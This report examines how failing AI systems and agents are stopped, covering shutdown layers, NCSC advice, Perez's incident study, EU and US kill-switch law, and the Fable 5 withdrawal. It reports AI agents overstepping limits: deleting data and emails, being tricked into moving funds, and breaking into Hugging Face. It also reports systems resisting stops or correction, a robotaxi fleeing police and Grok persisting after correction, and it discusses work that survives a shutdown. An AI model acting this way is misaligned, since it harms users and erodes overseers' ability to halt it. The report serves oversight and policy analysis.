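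The bank's delay gives staff a second chance to veto the payments. A cloud provider that waited a day before carrying out deletions would have given PocketOS the same chance. But a delay helps only if people know that instructions are waiting. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into a trading agent's dashboard and tricked the agent into moving funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in the cryptocurrency ether had left the wallet.

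Different ways of stopping an agent leave different parts of its work running.

| Intervention | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a stop message | Nothing, unless the agent receives it and complies | All of the agent's work |
| Ending the agent's program | New actions by that copy of the agent | Other agents, scheduled tasks and requests already sent |
| Cutting off its network access | New requests to outside systems | Work on the same computer and requests already sent |
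| Cancelling its credentials | New actions that need those credentials | Actions using other credentials, and requests that other systems have accepted |
| Cancelling requests in the receiving system | Work that is still pending | Effects of completed work, which someone has to reverse |

If the model runs on a provider's servers, as many do, cutting the connection to it also prevents the harness from getting new decisions, but it won't necessarily stop a script that the agent has already started. Axios adds that the most capable AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". A company that controls its own service still can't control copies of a model that others run independently. This limits what a kill switch, which some lawmakers want to require, can do.

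Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave records inconsistent. If it has removed a supplier's old bank details but not yet entered the new ones, the next payment may fail. Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting, or the same problem may resume.

### What the UK cyber security centre advised

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It was responding to several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. In a separate statement published by the NCSC, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying only on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

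In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. The NCSC adds that ending the agent's program may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the servers running the model.

Most of the advice concerns what to do before anything goes wrong. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. The network should allow only the connections the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire as soon as practical. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do before people notice a failure. At PocketOS, a token restricted to managing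 web domains would have prevented the deletion however slowly anyone responded.

The NCSC warns organisations not to rely on prompts alone. It notes that an agent can lose an important constraint when its context is compressed, and suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks. Repetition might have kept Yue's condition in the agent's context, but the agent could still have ignored it. If she had given the agent permission to read her inbox but not to delete from it, it could not have deleted her emails even after losing the condition.

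For riskier uses, the centre recommends human oversight alongside technical controls, with real-time monitoring and named people responsible for each agent. It suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, when more staff are available, and move to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier guidance, written by the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had warned that agents can act faster than people can review. Having more staff on duty would have helped more in an emergency like Yue's than in a deletion that took nine seconds.

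The August advice lists precautions but doesn't measure how well they work, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Organisations can test some of the precautions directly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell an agent to stop and then check that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. They should repeat the drill with several agents working together, since a test of one agent may miss what a group can do.

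## How often failing AI systems are stopped, and what the law requires

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) found that nothing stopped the AI system in 972 of 1,213 incidents (80%) from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm involving AI. Shutdown drills can't measure how often harmful systems are stopped, because a drill only tests whether one organisation can stop its own agents.

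### What stopped the systems, and what was missing

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

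The models recorded what stopped the system. If nothing did, they recorded whether someone could have stopped it and, if not, whether legal authority or technology was missing. Perez resolved differences between their records partly by rules he had set in advance and partly by his own judgement.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
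| Stopped by a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| Stopped by a court | 41 | 3.4% |
| Stopped by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| Stopped by a built-in technical control | 32 | 2.6% |
| Not stopped, although a stop was available | 340 | 28.0% |
| Not stopped, because legal authority was missing | 506 | 41.7% |
| Not stopped, because technology was missing | 126 | 10.4% |

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in controls, the closest thing to a kill switch, account for only 13% of the stops.

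Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts could easily have stopped consulting it, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. His examples of missing technology include a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.

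People can also fail to use a stop button that is right beside them. Perez describes an accident on an ordinary escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. He died ten days later. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

### Why agentic systems are stopped more often

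Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. The definition includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents. Someone stopped the system in 32% of agentic incidents, compared with 18% of non-agentic ones. Among incidents where no stop existed, the missing element was technology in 30 of 35 agentic incidents (86%) and 71 of 538 non-agentic ones (13%).

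These results seem to conflict, because the systems that most often had no technical means of being stopped were also the ones people stopped most often. The full breakdown, which can be calculated from Perez's totals, shows why. "Assistive" systems help a person make a decision.

| Outcome | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but not used | 190 (22%) | 103 (49%) | 47 (39%) |
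| Legal authority missing | 467 (53%) | 34 (16%) | 5 (4%) |
| Technology missing | 71 (8%) | 25 (12%) | 30 (25%) |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Someone had a usable stop in 71% of agentic incidents but only 39% of non-agentic ones. When a stop was available, people used it 45% of the time in both groups, so agentic systems were stopped more often only because a stop was available more often. For example, a robotaxi's owner can take it off the road and a regulator can suspend its permit, but nobody has that kind of control over a fake video that people have copied to a dozen platforms.

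The breakdown also qualifies Perez's conclusion that agentic systems usually lacked the technical capacity to be stopped. Missing technology explains only 30 of the 82 agentic incidents in which the system was not stopped. In 47 of the 82, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Perez's conclusion holds for the other 35, in which there was no way to stop it.

Assistive systems had a usable stop about as often as agentic ones, but people used it only 32% of the time. Automation bias could explain this, since people are most likely to accept advice from assistive systems, but the study did not record why people failed to act.

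Where no stop existed, legal authority was the missing element in 92% of incidents with economic harm, 90% with societal harm and 83% with harm from false or damaging information, but only 20% with physical harm. Of the 51 physical-harm incidents in which technology was the missing element, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

Perez found only two incidents in which a system worked against an attempt to stop or correct it. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept adding a political topic to unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they provide little evidence about the newest agents.

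### How far to trust the count

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer in 80% of incidents about what, if anything, had stopped the system. But two coders assigning categories at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time, because most incidents had no stop. The models agreed less often, in 60% of incidents, on whether a stop had been possible, compared with about 41% expected by chance. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the result in five.

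The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up well despite this. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 82.6% had no stop. The distinction between an unused stop and a missing one is much less certain, and the models disagreed about it in 273 of the 972 incidents. COMPAS illustrates the difficulty. Wisconsin's highest court heard a challenge to its use in sentencing and allowed it to continue with some cautions, so one could argue that a stop was available and the judges chose not to use it.

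The conclusion that law is the main gap depends heavily on how Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. He instructed the models to classify these incidents as lacking legal authority, because victims mainly need a legal duty on platforms to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models appear to have relied on this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents classified as lacking legal authority. If those 249 were counted as missing technology because nobody can reliably screen out such content, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tested reclassifying only 78 incidents, which lowered the share to 68%.

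The database also contains only incidents that became public. An engineer who shuts down a faulty model before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news. If 1,000 such cases went unreported, the true share of failures that someone stopped would be 56%, not 20%. Nobody knows how many there are, so the 80% figure describes only publicised failures, not the chance that any failing system will keep running.

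Another problem is that Perez applied his definition of a stop inconsistently. Under his rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. When a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, and he recorded no stop. But he counted Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash, and the grounding of the 737 MAX after its two crashes. The mall's patrols were still running when the robots were withdrawn, just as Uber's test programme was when it was suspended, so that does not explain the difference. He also counted a court order that cancelled one Robodebt debt, although the government had already stopped raising debts by that method.

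The count therefore includes both actions that stopped a harm in progress and actions that prevented a later one. Only the first kind reduces the severity of the original failure.

Perez did not measure how much harm each incident caused, which is the most important limitation for the question of severity. Even if he had, comparing stopped and unstopped incidents would not show whether stopping a system reduces harm, because regulators are more likely to act after the worst failures, as they did with the MAX. A proper test would need an estimate of the harm if nobody had intervened, which can be made for Knight Capital from its loss per minute.

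### The EU's stop button, and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act deals with stopping AI systems mainly in two articles. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

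If an employer found that its recruitment software rejected almost every applicant over 50, it would have to stop using the software and report the problem under Article 26(5). Other employers could keep using the software until they noticed the same problem, or until the provider or a regulator acted.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

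Perez criticises the Act for not defining a safe state and for giving no public authority the power to use the stop button. The missing definition matters because stopping a system partway through a task can leave records or payments in disorder. Giving officials the power to use the button matters less, because in a fast failure the person watching the system can act sooner than an official.

Regulators' own powers work more slowly. If they find that a system presents a risk, they can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That deadline may be reasonable for recruitment software but is far too slow for an AI agent. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide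 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Deployers may also struggle to tell when to suspend a system. They judge the risk themselves, using the provider's instructions, and usually cannot inspect the model. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's test procedures and requiring regulators to respond within a set time when a deployer sends credible evidence of danger.

### The right to ask for a person

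Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It protects individuals but does not require organisations to stop a system. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

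The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.

Article 22 helps someone wrongly refused a loan, who wants the case reconsidered rather than the software shut down. Like the tribunal appeals against Robodebt, it does much less about an error that affects thousands of people. From January 2027, Colorado will give people a similar but weaker right to request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

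### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. Three of these apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The others require suspending a service, halting illegal content or withdrawing a licence. A Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content.

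The Korean law comes closest to an official kill switch. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the law gives the power to many agencies and sets up no organisation to use it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

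Counting each of the forty separately makes stopping rules look slightly rarer than they are. Thirteen are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and none of those requires the company to end a conversation, even when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Counting the thirteen as one would raise the proportion with binding rules from 17.5% to 25%, which is still low. It wouldn't change Perez's more important finding that none of the forty specifies the order for shutting down the parts of an agentic system or who may authorise a restart.

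In their safety policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding development or release when risks are too high, but Perez found no provision in them for halting a model that is already running.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused two AI models to be withdrawn, though it had no law designed for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

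On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, which would have left no time to build a way to check users' nationality.

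The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company restored access in stages after training a classifier that blocked the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The order is unpublished, so this account relies largely on Anthropic's statements.

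The withdrawal was far broader than the problem. The government was worried about one way to bypass the safeguards, but its order covered everything foreign nationals did with the models. As a result, Americans also lost access, including defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm the withdrawal caused or prevented, so we can't say whether it was worthwhile.

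Whether stopping a failing AI system is worthwhile depends partly on how much of it is shut down. Suppose a flaw in an AI service has a 1% chance each day of causing £1 billion of damage, an expected loss of £10 million a day. Disabling the affected feature costs users £2 million a day, and shutting down the whole service costs them £50 million. Disabling the feature saves £8 million a day on average, while the full shutdown costs £40 million more than it saves. If the daily chance were 10%, the expected loss would be £100 million a day and even the full shutdown would be justified, though disabling only the feature would still be better.

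Companies can use a narrow stop only if they have already built one. Anthropic's new classifier was a narrow stop, but it came after more than two weeks of full withdrawal.

### A bill in Congress and a plan in California

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that bring in at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to be able to restrict users, reduce computing power, disable individual abilities or shut the system down completely.

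The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended conduct. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers.

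In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". On 18 September 2026, he ordered officials to reconsider the idea and report by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch. According to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca "Apagar la IA"* (2026), officials also had to consider whether an independent body should continually check that any switch works.

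The officials' report recommends that developers show that they can shut down their models and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed limits on that power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could act | After a covered incident | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
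| How much they could stop | As much as is proportionate to the incident | Only as much as is needed to remove the threat |
| During a legal challenge | The order stays in force | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| When the order ends | The bill sets no time limit | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Status | Introduced but not enacted | Published on 16 November 2026, and not binding |

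California's version is better designed in two ways. It would let officials act before harm occurs, although some of the federal bill's triggers, such as sabotaging a shutdown, could also come before any damage. It also states when a shutdown should end, which would have mattered to users of Fable 5.

Neither proposal was law as California's legislators prepared to return on 7 December, when they could introduce new bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The federal bill had gone to a House subcommittee. Newsom's office still described the federal government as leaving AI companies to police themselves in the November announcement reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

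California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law's threshold for reporting is high. Recommended changes would widen the definition of a critical incident and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, though reporting would still depend on the company noticing the problem.

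### For and against a mandatory kill switch

Supporters of a kill switch propose both requiring companies to keep a way to stop their systems and allowing governments to make them use it. The evidence is stronger for the requirement on companies than for the government power.

Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports Lieu's argument that AI companies have no legal obligation to maintain a way to shut down their systems, even as the systems become more autonomous. The risk of expensive failures gives companies some reason to build one anyway, but Knight Capital faced that risk and still had no procedure for disconnecting its router. A legal duty would also give regulators a reason to test the switch, which matters because shutdown controls can fail when needed, as the remote pump controls in Philadelphia did when the refinery caught fire.

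Perez supports the duty with his finding that when an agentic system had no stop, the missing element was usually technology. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because 23 of the 30 incidents he relies on involved vehicles or robots. The Tesla that drove under a trailer, for example, needed better hazard detection, and an off switch at the company's headquarters would not have saved the driver. Only six incidents involved software agents, the systems for which lawmakers mainly want a kill switch.

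Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposes the federal bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirement and stop competing to do better. A company could build a switch for its model and neglect the credentials, scheduled tasks and payment instructions that can stay active after the model is shut off. But this is a reason to broaden the requirement and test it, since companies with no requirement may do even less.

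Reason also blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, and compares the bill to them. The comparison is weak, because the bill would not make companies seek approval before releasing a model, and its high thresholds would spare small companies. But those thresholds would also leave out smaller developers' agents, however dangerous, and anyone who runs a copy of a model privately.

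A remote switch creates a security risk, since an attacker who fakes an official order could shut down a service that hospitals or banks depend on. Perez therefore argues that companies must verify who sent a command and whether that person is authorized to give it, and should do so with equipment the AI system cannot alter.

The argument for letting the government shut down AI systems is that a company may refuse to stop a profitable one. Cruise's executives kept their robotaxis on the road after the San Francisco crash until the state suspended the company's permits three weeks later. Under the federal bill, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily income from a system that just meets the $500 million threshold. But a system earning $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so a fine alone might not persuade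 its owner to comply.

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents while nobody knew the agents were OpenAI's. A government order is more useful against a harm that continues for days or weeks and comes from a known company that will not act.

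He also expects officials to misuse the power, and the Fable 5 withdrawal shows how a government can stop too much on evidence it does not publish. But that happened without a kill-switch law. A statute that required published reasons, the narrowest effective measure, quick court review and a fixed end date could restrain the government more than it is restrained now. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it followed a transparent statutory process.

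Stopping an AI system also does more harm when people have come to depend on it. The federal bill would have officials consider requiring companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or authorising payments. If a hospital can do this, officials have less reason to hesitate before shutting down a dangerous model, and patients are safer if the model fails on its own.
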